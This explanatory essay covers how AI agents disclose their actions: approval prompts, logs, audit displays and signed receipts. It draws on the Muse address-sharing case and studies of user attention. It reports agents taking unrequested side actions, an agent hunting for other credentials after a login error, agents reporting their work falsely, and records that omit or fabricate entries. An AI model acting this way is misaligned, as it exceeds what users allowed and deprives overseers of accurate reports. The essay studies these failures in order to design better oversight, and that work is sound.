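# Designing agent activity disclosures so that users notice what they did not ask for

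## What side actions are and how a user can learn of them

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for a user, such as sending messages, buying things or changing files. People usually give an agent its task in a sentence or two, which leaves most of the steps unspecified, so the agent may take steps they never asked for. An activity disclosure is anything that tells the user what the agent is about to do, is doing or has done, such as an approval prompt, a phone notification, a report at the end of the task or a log the user can open later. A disclosure only helps a user who notices what is in it, so designing one involves human attention as well as software.

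In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, was selling a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. As an experiment, he let Muse, the personal agent Meta had launched that month, deal with the buyers. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and agreed a pickup, all without Robb's knowledge, as Sataua reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (2026). The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 in the evening, while Robb was out, received an automatic reply from Robb's account saying "Yep I'm here!", and left at 9:38. Robb said he heard of all this from Muse only late that night, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*. By then Muse had also written to the buyer in Robb's name to apologise and suggest a pickup another day.

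Robb had granted a good deal of permission. Arntz (2026) notes in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* that he had entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, and when he later went through the activity with Meta, he learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said that the company's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb complained that he had expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or sending anyone to his building. Both men may well be right, so a definition of side actions has to specify whether to judge an action by the permissions the user granted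 or by what the user expected.

### What counts as a side action

A side action is something the agent did that the user neither asked for nor would consider part of the request. A user who orders a ticket doesn't ask the agent to open a web page or type a surname into a form, but would accept those steps as part of the order, so they are not side actions. The test is how the user understands the request, not what the permission settings allow. Muse may have stayed within its permissions, but arranging a visit to Robb's home was still a side action because Robb saw answering enquiries and inviting a buyer over as separate things.

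A definition based on permissions would be easier to apply, because software can check a setting but not what a user had in mind. Two users may also disagree about the same step, or one user may judge it differently once it has turned out badly. But a permissions definition would leave nothing to disclose in Robb's case, which is hard to accept. People also seem to care about the boundary for its own sake. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of "delegation regret" by Pochampally and colleagues, in which users often regretted that an agent had gone beyond what they meant to authorise even though they rated its work a success.

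Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train to Leeds for under £60, and the agent does so. It also starts a free trial of a railcard, a discount card for train fares, and the trial will renew at full price unless the user cancels. It moves a meeting with a colleague to make room for the journey, gives the ticket seller the user's phone number, and saves the payment card in the browser.

The agent could have had a decent reason for each of these. The railcard may have brought the fare under £60, but it is still a side action because the user wanted a cheap ticket, not a subscription. The phone number is less clear. Many users would consider giving it part of buying a ticket if the seller's form required it, but few would if the field was optional. The actions also differ in how far the user can undo them. Someone who finds out in time can cancel the trial, delete the saved card, and move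 the meeting back by sending the colleague another message, but the seller will still have the phone number.

Side actions are easy to confuse with other problems. If the agent books a train to Leicester or pays £75, the result is wrong, but the agent was attempting what the user asked for. If it returns with no ticket, the task has failed. If it picks the 9:15 over the 10:15, or a window seat, it has made an assumption to fill a gap in the request. The user may dislike the choice but cannot be surprised that the agent made one. Some assumptions are hard to separate from side actions. An agent that assumes the user would rather catch the train than keep the meeting has, in a sense, filled a gap, but by changing something outside the request.

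These distinctions matter for disclosure because a wrong fare or a missing ticket shows up in the result the user asked for and will probably check, while the railcard and the saved card show up elsewhere. Much of the research does not separate errors in the requested task from side actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users of agents that operate web pages by clicking and typing. They define unintended consequences as unanticipated, negative outcomes, and they sort the failures behind them by stage: understanding the request, acting on the page, producing the output, and handling errors and feedback. This definition includes an order for the wrong quantity but excludes a side action that benefited the user, which the user might still want to know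 about.

Some real cases are hard to classify. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Reuters, 2026) describes internal posts by Meta employees, one of whom received two bank balances along with his usual messages from Muse about fishing weather. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the figures were someone else's. If Muse invented them, he received a wrong result; if they were real, Muse had passed on another customer's data, and that customer could not see it happen. A second employee got a reminder from Muse to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she did not recall giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague then found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. The employee seems to have learned of this access only because of the reminder; had Muse read the notification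 and sent nothing, she would have had no reason to look. Meta calls the mishaps isolated incidents, according to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026).

### The forms of disclosure

Disclosures differ first of all in when they reach the user. The table lists the main forms in order of timing and shows what each might contain in the Leeds example.

| Form | When the user gets it | In the Leeds example |
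|---|---|---|
| Preview | Before an action, usually with a request for approval | A question whether to start a railcard trial that renews |
| Live trace | During the run, step by step | Every page and click, among them the one that saved the card |
| Alert | Around the time of one event, pushed to the user | A phone notification about the moved meeting |
| Summary | When the run ends | A few lines about the ticket, with or without the extras |
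| Receipt | After one completed action, to keep | Separate confirmations for the ticket and the railcard |
| Log | At any later time, if the user opens it | The stored traces and receipts of this run and earlier ones |

Products combine several of these. Muse requires approval for more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start approving by reflex. Meta says Muse also keeps a full audit trail, or log, according to Techlicious, a consumer technology site. So Robb's product had both a preview and a log. But his standing permission switched off the preview for Marketplace replies, and a log is of little use to someone who has no reason to open it. He got a message after the buyer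 had come and gone.

The timing of a disclosure limits what the user can still do. A preview is the only form in the table that reliably comes before the harm, but it interrupts the user each time. A live trace can in principle let users step in halfway, but only if they sit and watch, which defeats much of the purpose of handing the task over. Later disclosures can only help the user undo or repair the harm. That is enough for the railcard trial if the user reads the summary before the renewal date, but it is too late for the phone number.

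The forms also differ in who produces them. An agent usually writes its own summary, and agents sometimes report falsely what they did. A state difference lists what changed in files, accounts and settings between the start and end of a run, and other software compiles it without relying on the agent's report. Programmers already have something similar in the "diff", which shows every changed line of code. One participant in the survey by Mittal and colleagues habitually reviewed diffs "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed". For the Leeds trip, a state difference would show the new subscription, the moved meeting and the saved card. It could easily miss the phone number, which changed only the seller's records.

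### What users report

The study by Mittal and colleagues at Microsoft and Georgia Tech is the best available starting point on how often people encounter such behaviour and whether they think they would notice it. The researchers collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They made an initial list of failures from 120 posts that described them, then had a language model search larger samples for kinds they had missed, which added six. The resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 kinds of failure in seven groups. It covers how an agent carries out the work a user hands over, and excludes outages and cases where the agent is simply not capable enough, such as failing to solve a coding problem.

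A classifier built on the same language model then searched the whole collection and found 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 posts. Two kinds come closest to side actions. In "unsanctioned scope expansion" (498 instances, or 7.5 per cent), the agent acts on work outside the task. In "under-escalation" (276, or 4.2 per cent), it takes a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. The railcard would fall under scope expansion and the moved meeting arguably under both. Exposing information (2.5 per cent) and getting round a security control (1.3 per cent) also overlap with side actions. The most common complaints were about agents that ran on without making progress (15.4 per cent) and agents that ignored an explicit instruction (13.0 per cent). There were 81 complaints about agents that asked when they should have carried on, less than a third of the number about agents that failed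 to ask, though people may be less likely to post about a needless question.

All these figures are shares of reported failures, not rates per task. People choose what to post, and they favour striking or infuriating failures. The communities lean heavily towards programming, and r/ClaudeAI alone supplied 1,989 of the 4,367 posts. In a check against 95 posts that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, the classifier was rarely wrong about a failure it flagged (average precision 0.95) but found only about two thirds of those present (average recall 0.66). The 7.5 per cent figure for side actions covers only those that users noticed, because nobody can post about a side action they never noticed.

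In July and August 2026 the researchers surveyed 73 heavy users of agents, 45 per cent of whom worked in software engineering. Before seeing any examples, each participant tried to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Each participant then read short scenarios for five of the kinds, said whether anything similar had happened to them, and rated from 1 to 5 how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Between them, the participants now recognised all 23 kinds from their own experience. Unprompted memory was a poor guide to experience, which is one reason to doubt that users will reconstruct an agent's side actions unaided.

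The most important result for disclosure is that participants tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice. Across the 23 kinds, the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The serious and hard-to-notice kinds included under-escalation, circumventing security, and handing work to other agents without authority. Exposure of information had one of the two highest ratings for seriousness, 4.14 out of 5, but only one of its 14 raters reported ever experiencing it. That could mean that it rarely happens or that people rarely find out. Another result gives some support to the second explanation, because the kinds rated easier to notice were generally the ones that more participants reported having experienced.

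The correlation needs to be read with caution, however. Each kind of failure had between 14 and 17 raters, so the position of any single kind is uncertain. More importantly, participants read about a failure and judged how easily they would notice it, but the survey did not test whether they did. They may also have rated a failure as worse because it sounded hidden. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who only found it plausible, but anyone who reports experiencing a failure must have noticed it at least once. A direct test would show users real side actions and count how many they caught, and how often they objected when there were none.

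### Why a check of the result misses the extras

People who search for one thing can overlook another in plain view, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe demonstrated it with experts in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013). They asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report seeing it, and eye tracking showed that most of those twenty had looked directly at its location.

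A user who has just received a ticket to Leeds is also checking particular details, such as whether the city and day are right and whether the price is under £60. A line on the same screen about a railcard trial is not one of those details, so the user can look straight at it without taking it in. The line may be easier to notice than the gorilla, which had no meaning in a lung scan, because a mention of money may well catch the eye of someone who is about to pay. On the other hand, the radiologists were professionals searching carefully, and most people give a booking confirmation only a few seconds. The experiment makes it plausible that users can miss a side action in an accurate and complete display, but it doesn't measure what share of them would.

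Work on choice blindness suggests that noticing the line may not be enough either. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but in three of the fifteen rounds used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Participants noticed the switch immediately in about 13 per cent of these rounds, and in no more than 26 per cent even counting every later expression of suspicion. Some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

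An agent's user is in a somewhat similar position. A person who reads "railcard trial started" may suppose that they agreed to it at some point, perhaps by ticking a box, and may even find a reason why it was sensible. This extrapolates from a low-stakes choice between two strangers' faces. Unlike that choice, a request to an agent is typed, so the software can show it again. A disclosure that displays the original words next to the actions lets the user compare them without relying on memory, though the user may or may not do so.

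### Four views of what to do

Designers have four broad options. They can have the agent preview any consequential step that the user did not plainly request and wait for approval. They can have the software record every action in full, so that the user, or someone acting for the user, can later establish what happened. They can give the user a short report that sets what the agent did beside what the user asked for and makes any additional actions hard to miss. Or, if they think people will overlook too much whatever the display, they can choose not to rely on the user at all and instead restrict what agents can do, check their actions automatically and make those actions easy to reverse.

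## The case for asking before the agent acts

The argument for asking first is that some actions cannot be undone. Once Muse had sent Matt Robb's address to a buyer, telling him afterward could not get it back, whereas a question beforehand would have taken him a few seconds to answer. On this view, users need a preview of such actions, and summaries and logs are for actions they can review later.

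A preview also gives the user an easier job than a report does. The user has to approve or reject one proposed action, rather than search a summary for things they were not looking for, which most of the radiologists failed to do with the gorilla. The agent also doesn't have to guess whether the user would count a railcard as part of a cheap ticket, because it can ask.

### The OpenClaw study

Evidence that users want the agent to ask before it acts comes mainly from one small study. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech try OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable. Each did the same five tasks in the same order, with invented documents and a test email account.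 After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven measures, three of which appear below, and wrote down what was most confusing or risky.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
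| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which files to submit for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In the email task, OpenClaw sent the message without showing it first, and all 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part. Eighteen wanted a preview. Students wanted to approve the agent's action significantly more on this task than on any other, and their trust was significantly lower than on three of the other four. The submission check drew the least demand for approval, although the researchers had designed it as the task with the highest stakes. The agent only identified a file, which the student could check before handing anything in. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that users want to approve an action when it is irreversible and affects other people, and that high stakes alone don't produce the same reaction.

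The researchers acknowledge that their study cannot show which feature of the email mattered. It was irreversible, went to another person, had social consequences, and was a different type of action from the rest. It was also the task the agent did worst. The fixed order of tasks may have influenced the responses, and asking people for the most confusing or risky aspect encourages complaints. Still, all 20 participants made the same complaint about a message they knew was going to a test account.

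A bigger difficulty here is that the task was to draft and send the email, so sending it was not a side action. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the message but still wanted a check first, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". The email result therefore shows that people want a last look at some actions they did request.

In the planning task, OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file without saying so, which surprised 8 of the 20 students. One complained that it had created an additional file and "failed to mention" it. Yet the average wish to be asked for approval on that task was only 2.55. These students seem to have wanted to be told about the file more than to be asked about it, and for such cases Pochampally and colleagues recommend a running activity log.

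### Delegation regret

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction delegation regret and distinguish it from two older ideas in automation research. A trust violation occurs when someone relies on a system and it makes an error. Automation surprise, which Nadine Sarter and David Woods described among pilots, occurs when a system does something correct but unexpected and leaves its operator confused about what it did or why. In delegation regret, the user understands what the agent did and accepts that it acted competently, but would have wanted a say.

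Wrongly buying a ticket to Leicester would be a trust violation, which better output would prevent. A user who found the meeting moved and couldn't work out why would experience automation surprise, which a clearer account of the agent's past actions would resolve. A user who understood that the railcard had lowered the fare, but still wished the agent had asked, would feel delegation regret. Only a question in advance would have given that user a say over the railcard.

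The definition is clearer than the evidence for it. Students rated the email's success 3.70 on average, with a wide spread, so some probably disliked the result as well as not being asked. The study also measured people's preferences after the event, not whether they could detect a side action. The twelve students who expressed no surprise at the schedule file may not have minded it, or may not have noticed it.

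### How a confirmation gate works

A confirmation gate is a preview that holds the agent until the user answers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey, describes some gates that compare each command with a list of dangerous patterns and others that follow rules the user has written. Other gates depend on the model recognising that an action is consequential. Google's Chrome browser has used both a fixed list and the model's judgement for its agent. Software checks for banking and medical sites against the list, which works every time for the sites on it. Before a purchase or a message, the agent "will try to pause", according to Google's wording quoted by 9to5Google, but the model may fail to do so. Google warns in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* that the agent might complete a purchase without permission, and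 it holds the user responsible if that happens.

The preview then has to show enough for the user to decide. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, when ChatGPT uses tools offered by a website, it explains what sensitive information it will share, where it will send that information and why, and asks for permission even if the user has already approved the task. A prompt like that would have shown Robb his address and the name of the buyer about to receive it.

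Coding agents often ask users to approve a command without showing what it would do to their files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed only the command. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent execute whatever code the script contains.

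Many gates offer more options than yes and no. The user may be able to edit the details before approving, approve with a comment, take over the step, or give standing permission for similar actions. Editing is especially useful against side actions, which often come bundled with something the user wants. A user who wants the ticket but not the railcard can remove the railcard without refusing the whole purchase.

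### What current agents ask about

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, asks for confirmation before actions that could be hard to reverse or could create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Permission to use a website does not count as approval for such actions. Robb complained that, in Muse, one broad permission had covered both. For connected apps such as email or a calendar, users choose how much the agent may do without asking. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending messages, editing records, making purchases and sharing sensitive information among the actions that may need additional review.

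Google designed its personal agent, Gemini Spark, to ask before it sends communications, modifies the user's data, makes purchases or submits web forms, according to *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. It also shows a plan before it starts browsing, and may hand the browser to the user to enter passwords and payment details.

Anthropic requires its browser agent to ask before some actions and bans it from others. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, users can approve each action, let an automated check decide, or skip approvals. In every mode, the agent needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information on a website. It may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete anything, even if the user permits it.

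No company's rules mention railcards, so applying them to the Leeds booking takes some judgement. Claude in Chrome could not have bought the ticket at all. For an agent that could, the gates would probably work as follows.

| Side action | Would a gate catch it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Railcard trial that renews | Very likely | It is a financial commitment, though one approval at the checkout might cover both ticket and trial |
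| Moved meeting | Likely | It changes the user's calendar and affects a colleague |
| Phone number given to the seller | Uncertain | A prompt may appear for the booking form, but the user would have to spot the number in it |
| Saved payment card | Unlikely, unless the user takes over the payment | Ticking a box on a payment page creates no new commitment |

The argument for asking first is strongest for the phone number, because the user cannot take it back. But phone number fields are common on websites, and a prompt about the whole form would look like part of the booking.

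### Actions nobody foresaw

A gate only stops actions that a designer, the user or the model has identified as consequential, and nobody can list every side action in advance. Reading is an obvious gap. In the OpenClaw study, several students were uneasy that the agent had read unrelated financial documents while looking for the tuition deadline. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and, without asking, began to search configuration files for other credentials. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, allows simple file reads without a prompt because they change nothing, but a user may still object to them.

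Designers can require the agent to ask before more kinds of action. Mistral's agent, Work, stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. That rule would make the agent ask before moving the meeting, even if no one had thought of meetings in particular, though it could still read without asking. The rule also means more prompts, most of them for things the user plainly wants.

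### Approval by routine

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic earlier reported 93 per cent. Most prompts concern safe commands, and an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans give people more to disagree with, but the contrast suggests that users do object when a question seems worth considering.

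In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. That pattern fits habituation, a familiar worry with phone permission prompts.

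Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. They had no code of their own to lose, and people may take more care on their own machines. But the planted commands were blatant, and a free trial or a ticked box looks far more innocent.

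Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the action had been approved automatically. Some users accept that risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session.

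Experienced users also rely more on automatic approval. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* recounts a separate Anthropic study from February 2026, in which users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. But interruptions also rose, from about 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that users switch from approving each action to stepping in when needed. That may be sensible in programming, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file, but it offers little protection against an email or a disclosed address, because the user would have to be watching at the right moment.

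### Policies for each type of action

Defenders of asking first can reply that these products ask about the wrong things. Pochampally and colleagues propose separate settings for each type of action. An agent might always ask before sending email, never ask before searching files, and ask once before writing a file, then remember the answer. Ratings from the students in their study fit this idea, since the same students wanted approval for the email but little approval elsewhere. The researchers did not test such settings, and they warn that users who find them too complicated may choose something overly permissive.

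A later experiment gives the proposal only limited support. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules in advance for categories of consequence, such as the use of private data, and could set each to "allow", "ask" or "never". These policies blocked less overreach than either of the two designs the researchers compared them with, although only one of the differences was statistically reliable. The main reason was that participants had mostly put off the decision by setting 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

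So a policy helps most when the right answer can be fixed in advance. In this experiment, a policy of "never" for private data would have blocked every overreaching use of it without blocking anything the task required. Three other categories mixed wanted and unwanted actions, so any fixed answer would have been wrong for some of those actions. A rule against starting subscriptions is easy to write and would have stopped the railcard, but a rule against giving out a phone number would also stop every booking that requires one.

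## The case for a full record the user can inspect

Supporters of a full record argue that anyone writing rules for what an agent should disclose is unlikely to anticipate railcards, or the next odd thing an agent does while looking for a cheap ticket. If the software records every action, nobody has to decide in advance which ones matter. The railcard trial and the saved card are recorded along with the ordinary clicks, and the user can decide afterwards whether anything was out of order. Recording also doesn't interrupt the user, so there are no prompts to approve by reflex.

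Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, goes further and treats such a record as a right. People can already ask to see the data companies hold about them, and Zhang argues that they should also be able to see a complete and verifiable record of what agents did for them, at least on their own computers. Users could check any decision later without having to control each one, since that would defeat the purpose of delegating.

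The view works best for side actions that the user can still reverse, which in the Leeds example means everything except the phone number.

### What users want to know afterwards

Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed 16 people aged 20 to 38 about OpenClaw and similar agents. Some had little technical background, some had configured AI tools, and some were experts who had deployed or inspected agents. The interviews covered two scenarios. In one, the user installs a third-party skill, an add-on that gives the agent new abilities. In the other, the agent gets a Python project running on the user's computer and may change other things along the way.

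Twelve of the 16 participants knew that skills were risky but could not explain what a skill could do. Many thought of the agent as an advanced chatbot, and some assumed that it would stop and ask before each meaningful step. Participants could name documents and passwords for online services as being at risk, but tended to overlook browser data, system settings and programs left running in the background. One worried that "afterward I may have no idea what else it changed". Several doubted that uninstalling the agent would remove everything it had added.

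Participants at every skill level wanted warnings beforehand and also a way to see what the agent had touched, changed, downloaded and opened, and why. One thought the most useful thing would be "a summary of what is still there now".

The students in the OpenClaw study mostly wanted a preview of the email, but sending an email is a single event. Setting up a Python project can involve dozens of small changes, which few users could judge one at a time. Peng and Li also showed their interviewees rough designs for audit screens and asked which were most useful. This may have encouraged the interviewees to ask for an audit screen.

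### The AgentTrace display

Peng and Li responded with AgentTrace, a design that sorts the record of a run into five views:

- The task timeline groups small operations into steps that a person can follow, such as "install dependencies". The user can open a step to see the operations inside it.
- The resource map lists what the agent touched, including files, websites, credentials and the people or services it contacted.
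- The permission history gives the tool and account behind each major step, and whether the user approved it.
- The provenance view links each action to whatever prompted it, which might be the user's request, an instruction in a skill or text on a web page.
- The summary of persistent changes lists whatever outlasts the task, such as new files, saved credentials and scheduled jobs.

For the Leeds trip, the last view would show the railcard trial, the moved meeting and the saved card. It would probably leave out the phone number, although the resource map might include it. The provenance view comes closest to capturing what makes something a side action, because it could trace the railcard to an offer on the seller's page instead of to the user's request. But some people who tried AgentTrace found that view the hardest to understand.

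### The test with 12 people

Peng and Li tested AgentTrace with 12 people who had not taken part in the interviews. Each person inspected three finished runs. In the first, the agent got a Python project working; in the second, it installed a third-party skill; and in the third, it completed its task but left behind an open network port and a program or scheduled job. Participants saw each run twice, once in AgentTrace and once as a chat-style summary with a simplified log, and the researchers varied the order. After each viewing, participants answered factual questions, picked out actions that seemed risky or unnecessary, and said what they would undo.

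| Measure | Summary and simplified log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of the clean-up plan, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

All three differences were statistically significant. With the summary, participants often noticed obvious steps such as installing a package but missed edited settings and open ports. Their clean-up plans were vague, for instance "I would uninstall it". With AgentTrace, they more often named the specific files, packages and background jobs to check.

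These results are hard to apply to everyday use because the researchers told participants to work out what had happened and what might be risky, then asked directly about things like changed settings. A user who has just received a working project, or a ticket, gets no such hint. Even with the hint and the better display, participants missed about a quarter of the risky actions.

Participants saw each run in both displays, so they could also use what they learned from the first viewing in the second. Varying the order spreads that advantage across both displays, but the averages still combine first and second viewings, and a real user would normally look once at most. Peng and Li don't report how often participants objected to harmless steps, so a display that made everything seem suspicious could have scored well on the second measure.

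AgentTrace was also a mock-up showing prepared runs. In the design, the timeline can emphasise potentially risky steps, and the researchers' examples of these (edited shell settings, open ports, packages installed for the whole computer) closely match the actions they planted. If the test version used that emphasis, participants may have relied more on the highlighting than on reading the record. A working product would have to choose what to highlight automatically, so someone would still have to foresee which actions matter.

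The gains are large enough that some would probably remain under a stricter test. They apply most directly to people who already suspect a problem, and those people are also the most likely to open a record.

### How a signed receipt works

AgentTrace assumes that the underlying record is accurate, but in practice the software that runs the agent usually writes that record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting that software. It also found unintended gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left out some of the model's attempted actions in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, because it rejected certain replies and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The resulting records contained no false information, but they gave no sign that actions were missing.

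A signed receipt is meant to give the user something firmer. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello in which the service that receives the agent's request issues the receipt. If the railcard company used it, the process would go like this:

1. The agent presents a digital token that authorises it to act for the user. The token also contains a public key with which others can encrypt messages to the user.
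2. The company checks the token, starts the trial and writes a receipt. This gives the type of action, the result, the time, and a hash of what the agent sent and of what it got back. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and any change to the data produces a different one.
3. The company encrypts the receipt so that only the user can read it, then signs it with a private key of its own. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the company signed the receipt and that nobody has altered it since.
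4. The company adds the encrypted receipt to a public log.
5. The user's software later searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Other proposals would put more in the receipt. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents, requires the receipt to identify the person the agent was acting for, the policy that allowed the action and anyone who approved it. Those fields would help a user who had approved only a ticket.

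A hash chain is the simplest way to make later changes to the log detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole chain can hide an edit by recalculating every later hash. A public log makes that much harder. It combines the hashes of all its entries in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, represents the entire log. Independent witnesses sign the root, so changing an entry later would produce a root that doesn't match the one they signed.

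Public logs of this kind already protect the certificates that identify websites. Zhang built a local version for agents, called PunkGo, and tested it by recording five actions and then changing the third directly in the database. The check against the original root failed, which revealed the change. In a log of 10,000 entries, the proof that one entry belongs there is only 448 bytes. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could rebuild the whole log, and PunkGo does not yet have outside witnesses to expose that.

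### Why it matters who signs

A signature only shows who vouches for a record. In Abhinaba Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that runs the language model signs a receipt for each tool the model uses. The model has no access to the signing key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for an email search that never ran. This is useful against a model that invents things, but the company operating the program could still forge a receipt or leave one out.

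A receipt from the railcard company is stronger evidence than the agent's own log because the company received the order itself and keeps its signing key away from both the agent and the agent's operator. But the company gains from the trial and could sign a false receipt. Figuera admits that Sello cannot detect this from one receipt, and suggests comparing receipts from several services involved in the same transaction.

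Dai and colleagues showed that sealing a record adds little when the tool that writes it also applies the seal. They modified aider, a coding tool, to write false records on 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply on half of them and inventing a sentence on the others. The hash chain that sealed the records passed verification on all 28, because a chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the tool wrote it, and these entries were false from the start.

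Missing entries are the harder problem for anyone who wants a full record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log contains three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway shows that four left the agent's account. Someone who read only the agent's log would not know about the fourth email, which either the agent or a person sharing the account may have sent.

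Sello has a similar weakness. It produces no receipt when an agent acts without calling a participating service, and the operator of the public log could return ten receipts and withhold ten more. Figuera also reports that no service has adopted it. PunkGo keeps everything that agents properly submit, but agents carry out commands elsewhere and then report the results, so the log contains only what they claim to have done. PunkGo also keeps no entry for actions it rejects. Both fall well short of the complete record that Zhang wants people to have, although a reliable account of who claimed what, and when, can still help in a dispute.

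Comparing two independently written records is the most promising remedy. Dai and colleagues kept a separate log of everything that passed between the agent's software and the model, and of the programs and file changes on the computer. Software then compared this log with the agent's own record. On 84 runs whose records it had never seen, it caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and flagged none of the unaltered records. Human readers had a harder task because they saw only the agent's record. In an earlier set of runs, three people read each record, and the majority recognised 37 per cent of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the others. Software that can compare a record with a second one seems better suited to finding gaps than human readers are.

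### The Leeds trip as a list of receipts

Suppose that every service involved in the Leeds booking issued receipts like Sello's. Leaving aside searches and page visits, the user would have something like this:

| Action | Who could sign | What the receipt would establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start railcard trial | Railcard company | The company accepted the order at a given time | Whether the user wanted a trial, and when it renews unless the company adds that |
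| Buy ticket | Ticket seller | The booking succeeded | Which personal details the agent gave |
| Save payment card | Software on the user's computer | The software reports that it saved the card | Whether that software recorded everything |
| Move meeting | Calendar service | The agent's token was used to change the calendar | Why the agent moved it |

The phone number has no row because the agent sent it as part of the booking. A standard Sello receipt would contain only a hash of the completed form, and the user could not read the number from the hash. If the user's software had kept a copy of the form, it could check that copy against the hash. Sharing the number is the only side action the user cannot reverse, and the receipts would not show it unless the seller chose to list the details it received.

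No outside service can sign for the saved card, because it never left the user's computer. Comparing the computer's state before and after the task would catch it more easily.

### Evidence and notice

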